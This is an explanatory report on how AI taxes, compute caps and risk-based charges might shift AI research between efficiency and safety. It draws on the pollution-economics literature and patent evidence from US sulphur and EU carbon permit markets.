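# How AI Taxes and Compute Caps Change the Direction of AI Research

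## What are AI taxes and compute caps, and why would they change what researchers work on?

An AI tax is a charge that a government levies on building, running or selling artificial intelligence. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation developers may use for it. Both reduce some activity as soon as they take effect, and both also change which inventions are profitable. Developers profit from methods that need less computation if it is taxed or capped, and from making their systems less dangerous if the tax is on the danger those systems create. Environmental economists see the same pattern in pollution policy, where a charge on emissions lowers emissions this year and also gives engineers a reason to design cleaner plants.

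### The basic terms

The usual argument for such rules begins with an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If an AI system could harm the public and its developer would bear only a small part of the damage, the developer has too little reason to prevent it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) count higher electricity and water prices near data centres, lost jobs and catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI. The textbook remedy, from the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax on each unit of the activity equal to the harm that one more unit does to others.

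"Compute" means the computation used to develop and run AI. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chip-hours. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes two phases in which they use it. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model to set its internal numbers. In inference, the finished model answers users' requests. One request takes far less compute than a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use more compute for inference over time than it used for training. A limit on training runs alone therefore does not restrict much of the industry's compute.

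Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better training methods, better use of data and new model designs all raise it. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, so doubling efficiency on the same chips doubles effective compute. Safety research is work that lowers the expected harm from a system of given capability. The definition holds capability fixed because a developer can also lower expected harm without any research, by building a weaker system.

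A tax raises the price and lets each firm decide how much to buy, while a cap limits the quantity. The government may divide the capped quantity into tradable permits, each a right to use one unit, so that they go to the firms that can earn the most from them. Even without a permit market, a cap creates a hidden price. Suppose one more chip-hour costs $2 to rent and would earn the developer $5. The right to use that hour is then worth $3 to the developer, which economists call the shadow price of the cap. A high shadow price gives the developer a strong reason to find a way around the limit, and one lawful way is to invent something. Research that happens because a price or a limit made it more profitable is called induced innovation.

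### Two differences, four instruments

A rule can set a price or a quantity, and either can apply to compute or to risk, which gives four instruments. The popular summary that caps reward efficiency and prices reward safety leaves out whether the rule applies to compute or to risk.

| | Applies to compute | Applies to risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Sets a price** | *Compute tax*: a fixed charge per chip-hour | *Risk price*: a yearly fee equal to the estimated expected harm from a system |
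| **Sets a quantity** | *Compute cap*: no training run above 10²⁵ operations | *Risk ceiling*: no release if the estimated yearly probability of catastrophe exceeds a legal maximum |

The popular claim is based on comparing the bottom-left cell of the table with the top-right cell. Two things change between those cells, so the comparison can't show which one makes the difference.

Suppose an AI system has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, so its expected harm is $100 million a year. If the developer is charged that amount for the risk, a safety method that halves the probability saves it $50 million a year. Under a compute tax, the same method saves nothing, because the developer uses as many chip-hours as before. An algorithm that trains the same system on half the compute would halve the compute tax but leave the risk charge unchanged. A price on compute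 can therefore reward efficiency. A quantity limit on risk can also reward safety, because a developer whose best system is already at the limit can release a stronger one only after finding a way to make it safer. The safety method is then worth whatever the stronger system would earn.

Most of the contrast in the slogan, then, comes from what the rule applies to, but the choice between price and quantity also matters. When an algorithm makes each chip-hour more productive, a developer under a compute tax may respond by buying more chip-hours, while a developer at its compute cap cannot. A developer well below a risk ceiling gains nothing under that rule from further safety work, whereas under a risk price (or a market in risk-weighted permits) the developer would gain financially from each further reduction in risk.

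The two columns would matter less if compute were a good measure of risk. It is a usable measure at a single moment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends training compute as a signal of danger because it tracks capability, is essential to training, and can be estimated beforehand and checked afterwards. The article also warns that compute is "not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be", and that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires. A compute tax therefore starts as a rough price on risk and becomes less accurate with every improvement in efficiency, which the tax itself encourages.

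### Why later technology can outweigh the first effect

The immediate effect of a rule might be fewer chip-hours this year or the prevention of a dangerous release. Its effect on technology arrives later and accumulates. AI methods change quickly, so a government can't reasonably ignore this later effect as it could in a field where methods hardly changed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research on image classifiers and language models in which better algorithms did as much as doubling training compute every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

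At such a pace, a developer forced to halve its compute regains its old level of effective compute in nine months, and one forced to cut it by nine tenths regains it in two and a half years. The cap still holds back such a developer compared with a world without the rule. Whether the gap lasts depends on what the rule does to the *rate* of algorithmic progress, and small changes in the rate go a long way. Suppose a cap keeps physical compute at half of what it would otherwise have been:

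- If efficiency goes on doubling every nine months, effective compute stays at half its unregulated level for good.
- If the hunt for savings shortens the doubling time to eight months, the gap closes after six years. With a doubling time of six months it closes after eighteen months, and from then on the capped developer is ahead of where it would have been.
- If researchers short of compute for their experiments need twelve months per doubling, effective compute falls to a quarter of its unregulated level after three years.

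These calculations show that a rule's effect on research can cancel or double the rule's initial effect within a few years. They are not forecasts, and they don't show which of the three cases is realistic.

The direction of induced research also matters to people outside the firms under the rule, because inventions spread. If a cap in one country leads a developer to find an efficient algorithm, that algorithm works just as well in a country without a cap, or for a smaller firm that could not previously afford a capable model. A good safety method can also spread to developers who never paid a risk charge. Economists call these benefits spillovers.

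### Taxes under discussion in December 2026

The public debate about AI taxes has mostly been about money and jobs. The idea of a compute tax moved from the fringe to the mainstream in the first half of 2026. According to Business Report's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, supporters want the tax to offset job losses, slow automation and raise revenue.

Economists disagree about what such a tax should fall on. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Future tax policy*, a January 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, distinguish final AI services from productive capital such as chips and data centres. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, reads them as more sympathetic to taxing the services, and opposes taxing the capital. He argues that compute is used in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it raises costs at every later stage of production.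 He adds that legislators would find it very hard to define taxable compute, that data centres could move to Canada or the Gulf states, and that compute may deserve a subsidy if its use lowers costs for everybody else. These are serious objections to a tax meant to raise revenue. They are weaker against a tax meant to correct a harm, because his main point relies on a theorem that intermediate goods should not be taxed, and that theorem assumes no such harm exists. Albrecht does grant that a compute tax would slow automation.

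A token tax is a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes and that AI companies bill for. In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose charging it as a percentage on inference at the point of sale. Their reasons are shrinking tax revenue, falling living standards, the disempowerment of citizens and inequality between countries. They judge, without measuring it, that the risk to innovation is low for a token tax and high for a tax per FLOP.

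Several proposals have reached the U.S. Congress. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a House bill of 6 August, would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% and 3% while unemployment is at or below 5%, rising if unemployment does. The money would fund a public employment programme, and the sponsors' argument in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) is entirely about layoffs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in the companies. Other senators would tax data centres. *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes a draft by Ron Wyden for an excise tax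 on gross revenue, with no rate set yet, and a 10% version from Ruben Gallego.

Almost none of these is a compute tax in the strict sense. Under a 2% charge on token value, a developer that finds a way to serve the same tokens at the same price on half the chips still owes the same amount. It saves money on chips, as it would without the tax, so the tax adds no incentive to use less compute. A tax on a data centre's revenue works the same way. An electricity tax comes closer. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They note that a tax on energy or water may push AI companies towards more efficient training and inference, whereas a tax on reserved capacity would push them towards steadier demand. But even an electricity tax rewards better chips and cooling as well as better algorithms.

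Existing tax law, by contrast, helps fund the building of data centres. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points to sales-tax exemptions, property-tax abatements and fast write-offs, so a modest new tax might only cancel part of a subsidy. His 34 options range from a water fee to a robotaxi tax, but none of the headings is a charge on catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen do include that risk among the harms that might justify a tax, and they name correcting harm as one purpose of taxation, along with redistribution and paying for oversight. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complained in August that the debate had turned to which tax to use before lawmakers had said what they wanted one to achieve.

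### Thresholds, pauses and bans

Several laws already set thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP, but they don't cap it. Crossing a threshold brings duties, such as evaluating the model or reporting incidents, though the training run remains legal. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds this way, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. An earlier US threshold, in President Biden's 2023 executive order, also triggered reporting, and President Trump revoked the order.

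Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would halt the training, modification and fine-tuning of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, and the department's head would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, the threshold would act as a compute cap on each system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A more efficient algorithm might let a developer stay under the compute cap, but it would not get around the permanent ban, which depends on what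 a system can do. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). The moratorium would limit the stock of hardware but not the compute used in any one training run. A bill in Britain seeks to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, Mother Jones reported. Of the American drafts, this is the closest to a risk ceiling, though it sets a size of harm without a maximum probability. Anthropic's chief executive,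 Dario Amodei, has since outlined further legislation to pace frontier development.

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a binding compute cap, or a tax that rises with the estimated risk of an AI system. The exceptions that come to mind fall short on inspection:

- The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban on superintelligence in November, but its author told Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city cannot currently enforce it.
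- Voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local measures that autumn, by the count in Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Those limits govern construction in one place, and a developer can build elsewhere.
- A California government report proposes that developers disclose the compute they devote to automated AI research and that the state have power to restrict it where it carries catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The legislature has yet to act on it.

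Federal bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump, who opposes mandatory licensing of new models, will keep his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says this makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Taxes have one procedural advantage over caps. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass fiscal legislation by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. This favours the policies in the price row of the table, and the current tax proposals closest to them are charges on revenue and data centres.

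## In theory, do pollution taxes or permits reward more innovation?

Environmental economists have compared pollution taxes with permits since the 1970s. They usually find that a tax gives a firm a stronger reason to adopt a cleaner technology than a fixed supply of permits does, because the price of permits falls as the technology spreads and the tax rate does not. The finding has many exceptions, which depend on three things that differ between AI developers and power stations: who invents the technology, how easily others can copy it, and what happens in the market for the product.

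### One invention under four rules

Suppose an industry consists of identical firms, each of which emits 10 units of pollution when unregulated. The marginal cost of abatement, meaning the cost of removing one more unit, is 10 times the number of units already removed. Removing 5 units therefore costs a total of 125, the area under a marginal cost line that rises from 0 to 50. A new device halves the marginal cost at every level, so removing 5 units with it costs 62.5.

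Under a tax of 50 per unit, a firm cuts emissions until removing another unit would cost more than the tax. With the old equipment, it removes 5 units for 125 and pays 250 in tax on the 5 it still emits, for a total of 375. With the device, it removes all 10 units for 250 and pays no tax, so it saves 125. Half of that saving comes from removing the first 5 units more cheaply, and half from removing the other 5 for less than the tax on them.

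A standard that requires each firm to remove 5 units provides only the first half of the gain. The firm saves 62.5 because its cost falls from 125 to 62.5, but it has no reason to remove a sixth unit.

Suppose the government auctions permits instead, 5 for each firm. Before the invention, firms bid the price up to 50 and each spends 375, as under the tax. Once every firm owns the device, removing the fifth unit costs 25, so the permit price drops to 25. Each firm then spends 62.5 on abatement and 125 on permits, so its total spending falls by 187.5.

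By the time the last firm decides whether to adopt, the others have already brought the permit price down to 25. Without the device, this firm would remove 2.5 units for 31.25 and buy 7.5 permits for 187.5, a total of 218.75. The device would lower its costs to 187.5, so it is worth only 31.25 to this firm. The other 156.25 of its saving comes from the lower permit price, which it gets whether or not it adopts.

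| Rule | Cost per firm before | Cost per firm after | Average gain if all adopt | Gain to the last adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 50 per unit | 375 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Standard: remove 5 units | 125 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 5 auctioned permits per firm | 375 | 187.5 | 187.5 | 31.25 |
| 5 free permits per firm | 125 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 31.25 |

### The industry's saving and the firm's incentive

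Milliman and Prince (1989) produced the field's best-known ranking, shown in the table's fourth column. According to Requate's (2005) survey of the theory, *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, they assumed that the whole industry adopts a new technology and then compared the total savings. Auctioned permits came first, taxes and abatement subsidies second, and free permits and standards last. Jung, Krutilla and Boyd (1996) reached much the same order but placed free permits ahead of standards.

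Requate and Unold objected in a 2003 paper that each firm decides for itself, not for its industry. A firm compares the cost of installing the device with its own gain, given what the other firms have done, so the relevant figures are in the last column.

Suppose installation costs 80. Every firm installs the device under the tax, because it is worth 125 to each of them, and none does under the standard. Under permits, a quarter of the firms install it. By then the permit price has fallen to 40 and the device is worth exactly 80 to the next firm, so the remaining firms do just as well by buying the permits that the adopters no longer need. Requate describes them as free-riding on the adopters. If installation costs 50 instead, every firm adopts under the standard and only about 58% do under permits. Either permits or standards can therefore produce the least adoption, depending on the installation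 cost, but a tax set for the old technology gives the strongest incentive of the three.

By the same reasoning, free and auctioned permits give firms the same incentive. Milliman and Prince ranked free permits lower because an invention reduces the value of the permits a firm already holds. But those permits lose value when other firms adopt the invention, whether or not the firm does. Its initial allocation therefore doesn't affect its gain from adopting, which is 31.25 for the last adopter under either system. The exception is an inventor whose licensing decisions move the permit price, because the permits it holds affect which price it prefers.

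Taxes can lead to too much adoption. If the harm from one more unit of pollution shrinks as pollution falls, a tax set for the old technology becomes too high after the invention, and firms install equipment that costs more than the harm it prevents. Under permits set for the old technology, firms install too little. Requate therefore doesn't conclude that taxes are better for society. He finds taxes and permits almost equivalent in competitive markets where the regulator foresees the invention or optimally adjusts the tax or number of permits to it.

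### Who collects the gain

These figures are gains to the firms that use the device, and an inventor can profit only from the share it can collect. In pollution control, the inventor is usually outside the polluting industry. Requate cites a study by Lanjouw and Mody (1996) which found that the machinery industry developed 81% of the inventions for cleaning up air emissions but used only 5% of them.

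Kolstad (2012), in *Regulatory Choice with Pollution and Innovation*, models such an outsider as an inventor with a perfect patent on a technology that cuts the cost of each unit of abatement by a fixed amount. The inventor charges polluters a fee per unit. Under a quantity rule, polluters must abate a given amount whatever it costs them, so the inventor sets the fee equal to the saving and keeps the whole gain. Under a price, a higher fee makes polluters abate less, so the inventor charges less than the full saving and the two sides share the gain. A government can set either instrument at a level that produces the best amount of research, so the two differ only in who gets the money.

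Kolstad does not mention that polluters in the example keep a share of the gain only if the invention saves them more per unit than the tax of 50. If it saves them 20 per unit, the inventor's revenue would be highest at a fee of 35, but no polluter will pay more than 20. The inventor therefore charges 20, each polluter abates 5 units as before, and the inventor collects 100 from each, the same as under a standard of 5 units.

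In *Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous*, Fischer, Parry and Pizer (1998) model the inventor as one of the polluting firms. It uses the technology itself and licenses it to the others for a flat fee, but they can use an imitation if the fee is too high. With 100 firms, the original device and no imitation, each of the other 99 firms would pay up to 125 for a license under the tax but only 31.25 under permits. The inventor itself saves 125 under the tax and 187.5 under auctioned permits. The device is therefore worth a total of 12,500 to its inventor under the tax and about 3,280 under auctioned permits.

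With perfect imitation, nobody buys a licence, so the inventor gains only its own saving, which is 187.5 under auctioned permits, 125 under the tax and 62.5 under free permits. This order matches Milliman and Prince's ranking, which fits an inventor that can't sell its invention but is a poor guide to adopters' incentives. Even an inventor with a small share of the market can save 187.5 under auctioned permits, because the other 99 firms use the free imitation, which lowers the price the inventor pays for its own permits.

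The form of the licence fee partly explains the difference between this result and Kolstad's. A fee on each unit abated raises a licensee's marginal cost, which can keep the permit price up. A flat fee leaves marginal cost low, so the permit price falls and firms will pay less for the licence.

Fischer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the inventor chooses how much to invest in research. In their benchmark case, 100 firms would optimally cut emissions by 20% before any invention, and the ideal amount of research would then lower abatement costs by a fifth. When firms could not imitate the invention, both kinds of permit led to less than 60% as much innovation as the tax. Auctioned permits led to more innovation than the tax only when an imitation delivered more than 70% of the original's improvement.

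The best rule for society also depended on other assumptions. The tax did well where each further unit of abatement was worth about as much as the last, because firms under a tax abate more after an invention and the extra abatement was still valuable. Permits did better where the value of further abatement fell steeply. The choice hardly mattered where imitation was weak and invention was so expensive that abatement costs fell by less than 3%. The paper concluded that each of the three rules could be clearly the best in some circumstances, and it gave no general ranking.

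Theory also leaves room to doubt that the reward for invention should decide the choice between taxes and permits. Kneese and Schultze argued in 1975 that how much an environmental policy encourages new technology was perhaps the most important test of it. *On the Implications of Technological Innovation for Environmental Policy* (Parry, 2001) compares the gain from invention with the gain from controlling pollution with existing equipment. If each unit of pollution in the running example does harm worth 50, removing 5 units avoids harm of 250 at a cost of 125, a net gain of 125 per firm without any invention. The best possible invention, one that removed all 10 units at no cost, would add 375, or three times as much.

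That is a ceiling, and Parry's more realistic cases fall well below it. He assumes research halves the cost of abatement over 10, 20 or 40 years, and he subtracts the cost of the research. If the best initial policy is a 40% cut, the gain from innovation is about equal to the ordinary gain in the 10-year case, 46% of it in the 20-year case and about 16% in the 40-year case.

### When a cleaner technology expands output

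The models so far leave out the market for firms' products. Scotchmer (2010) adds an energy market in *Cap-and-Trade, Emissions Taxes, and Innovation* and finds another reason a cap can discourage ambitious inventions.

In her model, producing E units of energy releases cE tonnes of carbon, where c is the emissions rate. Everyone may use the old technology, whose rate is c₀. An inventor owns a cleaner technology with a lower rate c and charges producers a royalty γ for each unit of energy they make with it. Producers compete until they earn no profit. To keep the algebra simple, producers' only costs are carbon payments and royalties.

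Under a tax of τ per tonne, a unit of energy costs c₀τ with the old technology and cτ + γ with the new one, where γ is the inventor's royalty. Producers will therefore accept any royalty up to (c₀ − c)τ. If the inventor charges that much, the price of energy stays at c₀τ, output stays the same, and the inventor receives a fraction (c₀ − c)/c₀ of what customers spend on energy. The inventor also has an incentive to license the whole industry, because a tiny discount is enough to persuade any producer that has not yet signed.

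Now replace the tax with a cap of C tonnes, and let q be the price of a permit. While both technologies are in use, both must break even:

- p(E) = c₀q for producers with the old technology
- p(E) = cq + γ for producers with the new one

Here p(E) is the price at which customers will buy E units. Solving the two equations gives γ = ((c₀ − c)/c₀) × p(E). The inventor takes the same fraction of the energy price as under the tax, but that price now falls as the technology spreads. Clean producers need fewer permits for each unit of energy, and other producers use the spare permits. Output therefore rises from C/c₀ towards C/c, which lowers the price of energy and, with it, the price of permits. Producers will then pay less for a licence that saves them permits.

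Scotchmer considers an industry in which output E sells at a price of p(E) = 2 − E, the old technology emits 1 tonne per unit of output, and each tonne does harm of 1. Before the invention, a tax of 1 per tonne and a cap of 1 tonne both give an output of 1 at a price of 1. If the invention cuts emissions to c tonnes per unit, the inventor earns 1 − c under the tax. Under the cap, the inventor's revenue rises as c falls to two thirds, then declines as c falls further.

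| New emissions rate (old rate = 1) | Licence revenue, tax | Licence revenue, cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

For small improvements, an inventor earns almost the same under a tax as under a cap. Under the cap, cutting the emissions rate by more than a third earns the inventor nothing extra. An inventor whose technology halves the emissions rate would not license it to every plant, because output would then reach 2 and the price of energy would fall to zero. The inventor earns most by licensing it for two thirds of production and leaving the rest to old plants. The cap therefore limits the reward for a large invention and also slows its spread.

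Scotchmer's result that a fixed tax rewards the inventor more than a fixed cap depends on demand being inelastic, meaning that customers spend less in total when the price falls. When demand is elastic, a lower price raises total spending, so the extra output under a cap benefits the inventor, and the cap can reward the inventor more than the tax. Suppose regulation in the same industry starts out stricter, with a tax of 1.5 or an equivalent cap of half a tonne, which puts the starting price in the elastic range. An invention that halves the emissions rate then earns 0.50 under the cap and 0.39 under the tax.

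The public also benefits differently under the two rules. In the inelastic case under the tax, output does not change, so the whole benefit of the invention is lower emissions. The cap leaves emissions unchanged, and the whole benefit is more and cheaper energy.

### How regulation divides research

A firm that does more research on reducing pollution may do less research on other things. Magat (1979), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on Innovation*, models a firm that splits one research budget between producing more output from the same inputs and polluting less. Once the firm can no longer speed up progress in both on a given budget, faster progress in one means slower progress in the other.

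Without regulation, the firm chooses whatever mix makes its productivity grow fastest. In Magat's model, a charge on pollution shifts the firm towards abatement until the productivity growth it sacrifices for one more percentage point of growth in abatement technology equals its pollution bill divided by its sales. A firm whose pollution bill is a tenth of its sales would give up a tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth for that extra point.

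A pollution charge may raise or lower a firm's total research budget. It makes abatement research more valuable, but it also reduces output, which makes better production technology less valuable. Magat therefore expects production technology to improve more slowly, but cannot prove this for every firm. A firm that did no abatement research before the charge will start some.

Standards and permits push research in the same direction as charges. The three have identical effects only if the charge keeps changing so that emissions stay at the standard's level throughout, and no firm expects its own inventions to move the charge. If the government instead holds the charge and the standard constant, Magat finds no general ranking. He also shows that a stricter standard doesn't always redirect research further. If a firm can't easily move labour between production and clean-up, and some further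 assumptions hold, the mix of research settles at the same point however strict the standard is.

He expects rules that prescribe a particular technology to lead to less invention, because a firm that discovers a better one may only get the regulator to require it sooner in all the firm's plants.

### Which assumptions hold for compute

Scotchmer's algebra applies to compute almost unchanged. Energy corresponds to AI capability and carbon to chip-hours, so the emissions rate becomes the compute needed for a unit of capability, and a cleaner technology becomes a more efficient algorithm. Under an industry-wide cap with tradable permits, a better algorithm lets developers offer more capability from the same chips, which lowers its price. Whether the inventor earns more under the cap or a tax then depends on whether buyers spend more in total on AI as it gets cheaper. If they do, the tax's usual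 advantage can disappear.

The interpretation does not carry over to AI, because emissions are the harm and compute is an input. Under a carbon cap, producers can find ways to make more energy without adding to the damage. Under a compute cap, developers can find ways to get more capability from the same chip-hours, and if danger grows with capability, it grows even when everyone obeys the cap. In Scotchmer's example, an invention that halves the emissions rate raises output by half under the cap. The extra output is a benefit for energy, but for AI it may be what the cap was meant to prevent. A tax is also less attractive for AI, because it would turn a better algorithm into fewer chip-hours at the same capability and roughly the same danger, whereas a pollution tax turns the invention into lower emissions.

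The pollution literature ranks rules by how strongly they reward inventions that reduce whatever is regulated. Those rankings are a reason to choose a rule only if that reduction is the goal, so rewarding more invention does not by itself make a rule better for compute.

Even the prediction that a tax leads firms to use less after an invention may not hold for compute. In the running example, the device cuts a taxed firm's emissions from 5 units to zero. An AI developer can't cut its compute to zero, because the chips produce what it sells, and an algorithm that gets more from each chip-hour can make it worthwhile to rent more chip-hours. Scotchmer's inventor can limit this by charging a royalty that keeps the price up. If the algorithm became common knowledge, nobody would collect a royalty. Halving the compute per unit of capability in Scotchmer's example would then raise output from 1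 to 1.5 under the tax and to 2 under the cap.

Compute also has a price already. Without regulation, a firm pays nothing to emit and gains nothing from a filter, so a tax creates the whole incentive. If a chip-hour rents for $2, a developer already saves $2 by doing without it, and a $1 tax only raises the saving to $3. Fischer and colleagues report that the economist William Nordhaus made a similar argument about carbon dioxide. He argued that energy already costs money, so a carbon price adds to an existing reason to save it, and the extra innovation is likely to be small unless the price rises a lot. A cap tight enough to multiply the value of a chip-hour would add a much larger incentive.

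The market for AI inventions also differs from the one in these economic models. Large AI developers do much of their own research on algorithms, use the results themselves, and keep them secret or publish them. Few sell licences in the way the models assume. That puts them nearer to the case of perfect imitation, where the inventor's own saving matters most and auctioned permits can reward invention better than a tax. But the models also assume many small firms, and only a few companies train the largest AI models. According to Requate, Juan-Pablo Montero found that where a few firms compete, an invention under tradable permits also helps the inventor's rivals expand, which weakens the incentive to invest. Under a standard, the rivals lose ground. For AI developers in a race, this effect on rivals could outweigh the differences shown in the table.

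Many proposed limits on compute would not create permits. A maximum for each training run, like the temporary one in the bill from Sanders and Casar, resembles the standard in the running example. Without permits, there is no permit price to fall as an algorithm spreads, so the incentive to innovate is not weakened in that way. The developer's reward is whatever it can earn from the extra capability it gets within the limit.

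In Magat's model, a firm gives up some progress in production to make progress in abatement. That trade-off fits compute poorly, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given capability also allows greater capability from the original amount of compute. A compute rule therefore largely encourages research that developers want for their products anyway. The rule may draw effort away from other projects, but it does not shift effort from capability to safety.

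His model fits a risk price better. Expected harm replaces emissions and safety research replaces abatement, so a charge on expected harm shifts research from capability to safety, at least where a project serves only one of the two. The running example then keeps its original meaning. If an inventor's safety method halved the marginal cost of reducing expected harm, the last developer to adopt it would gain 125 under a fixed risk price and 31.25 under a fixed supply of tradable risk permits. Both figures assume that a regulator can measure expected harm about as well as it can measure smokestack emissions.

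## What research did past taxes, permit markets and input limits produce?

Economists have tested the theory mostly on sulphur, carbon and fuel, and mostly by counting patents. Regulation can change both the amount of research on cleaner technology and its direction, meaning the problem researchers try to solve. Firms can also respond without doing research, by installing existing equipment, which economists call adoption. Adoption accounts for most of the emission cuts under the early permit markets.

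### Sulphur permits in the United States

Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, and can remove it from their exhaust with a device called a scrubber. From the late 1970s, US law made most new coal plants install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas, or 70% if their emissions were already low. A plant gained nothing by removing 95%. In 1990 Congress replaced this rule with tradable permits, which the dirtiest plants needed from 1995. Under the permits, a plant that removed more of the gas could sell the permits it no longer needed.

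*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001, a working paper published as a journal article in 2003) compared research under the two systems, using data on 180 scrubbers and on US patents for controlling sulphur dioxide since 1900. Popp combined the patents into a stock of knowledge, in which each patent counts most four years after it is granted and less after that. He then estimated how well that stock explained the share of sulphur that new scrubbers removed, after allowing for the rules each plant faced and the price of low-sulphur coal.

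The direction of research changed, but the amount did not rise. Patenting had peaked around 1980 and was lower in the 1990s. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run and had almost no effect on how much sulphur they removed. Patents from the 1990s also lowered running costs, but they improved removal too. Those granted in an average year raised removal efficiency by about 1.6% four years later. New scrubbers also removed more sulphur. Under the 90% rule, 44% of new scrubbers removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more, while 73% of those installed under the 1990 law removed at least 95%.

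Popp compares one period with another and has no group of plants that stayed under the old rule, so anything else that changed in 1990 could have contributed. The law also gave extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90% of their sulphur, which subsidised good scrubbers in a way that a pure permit market would not. The improvement also seems to have faded, because *Adopt or Innovate* (Calel, 2020) extended Popp's data and found that new scrubbers became less efficient after a burst of installations in the mid-1990s.

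Margaret Taylor's 2012 study, *Innovation Under Cap-and-Trade Programs*, measures the amount of research by counting patents before and after trading began in two markets. One was the sulphur market, and the other covered nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power stations, in the north-eastern states. According to Berkeley Lab, where she works, patenting peaked before the programmes became law. Once trading began, it dropped to levels last seen in 1970, when national regulation of the two pollutants started. Patenting fell across technologies with a wide range of costs and designs, according to the abstract quoted in Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven't stimulated innovation* (2012).

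Her explanation is that almost everyone overestimated how hard the caps would be to meet. Popp reports that early forecasts put first-phase sulphur permits at $250 to $350 per ton, but prices soon fell towards $100. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheap to ship. Taylor (2018), in *On Innovation Decision Science*, adds that plants ran their existing scrubbers harder, and that north-eastern utilities cut nitrogen oxides by using nuclear and gas plants more and buying off-peak power from other regions. Firms saved up so many unused permits that the market expected low prices for years. Many firms then cancelled investments in clean technology, and inventors had less reason to keep working on it.

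Taylor concluded that permit markets do not inherently sustain private research. Grist's *Does cap and trade produce technological innovation* instead blames lenient caps, since a stricter cap would have raised both the permit price and the reward for invention. Taylor's data can't settle this, because neither market had a strict cap. She would probably reply that lenient caps may be normal, since she observes that legislators seldom set targets without evidence that industry can meet them. A fixed tax would have kept the reward for removing a ton the same no matter how cheap western coal became.

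The early peak in patents also suggests that inventors respond to expected rules as well as existing ones. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, had already found that inventors in sulphur control responded to both actual and anticipated regulation, and that regulation stimulated invention more than public research spending did.

### Carbon permits in Europe

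The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps emissions from about 12,000 power stations and industrial plants and lets them trade permits. It leaves out small plants to reduce administrative work. For example, it covers a paper mill only if the mill can make more than 20 tonnes a day. A firm with one large mill can therefore be regulated while a firm of similar size with several small mills is not. The unregulated firms give researchers a comparison group, which the American studies lacked.

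Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, matched 3,428 firms regulated by the EU Emissions Trading System with unregulated firms that had similar resources and patenting histories, then compared how each group's patenting changed after the system began in 2005. Low-carbon patenting by the matched regulated firms was 36.2% higher than it would have been without the system. Across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms in their data, the increase was 9.1%. Patents for other technologies rose very slightly, so low-carbon research did not displace other work.

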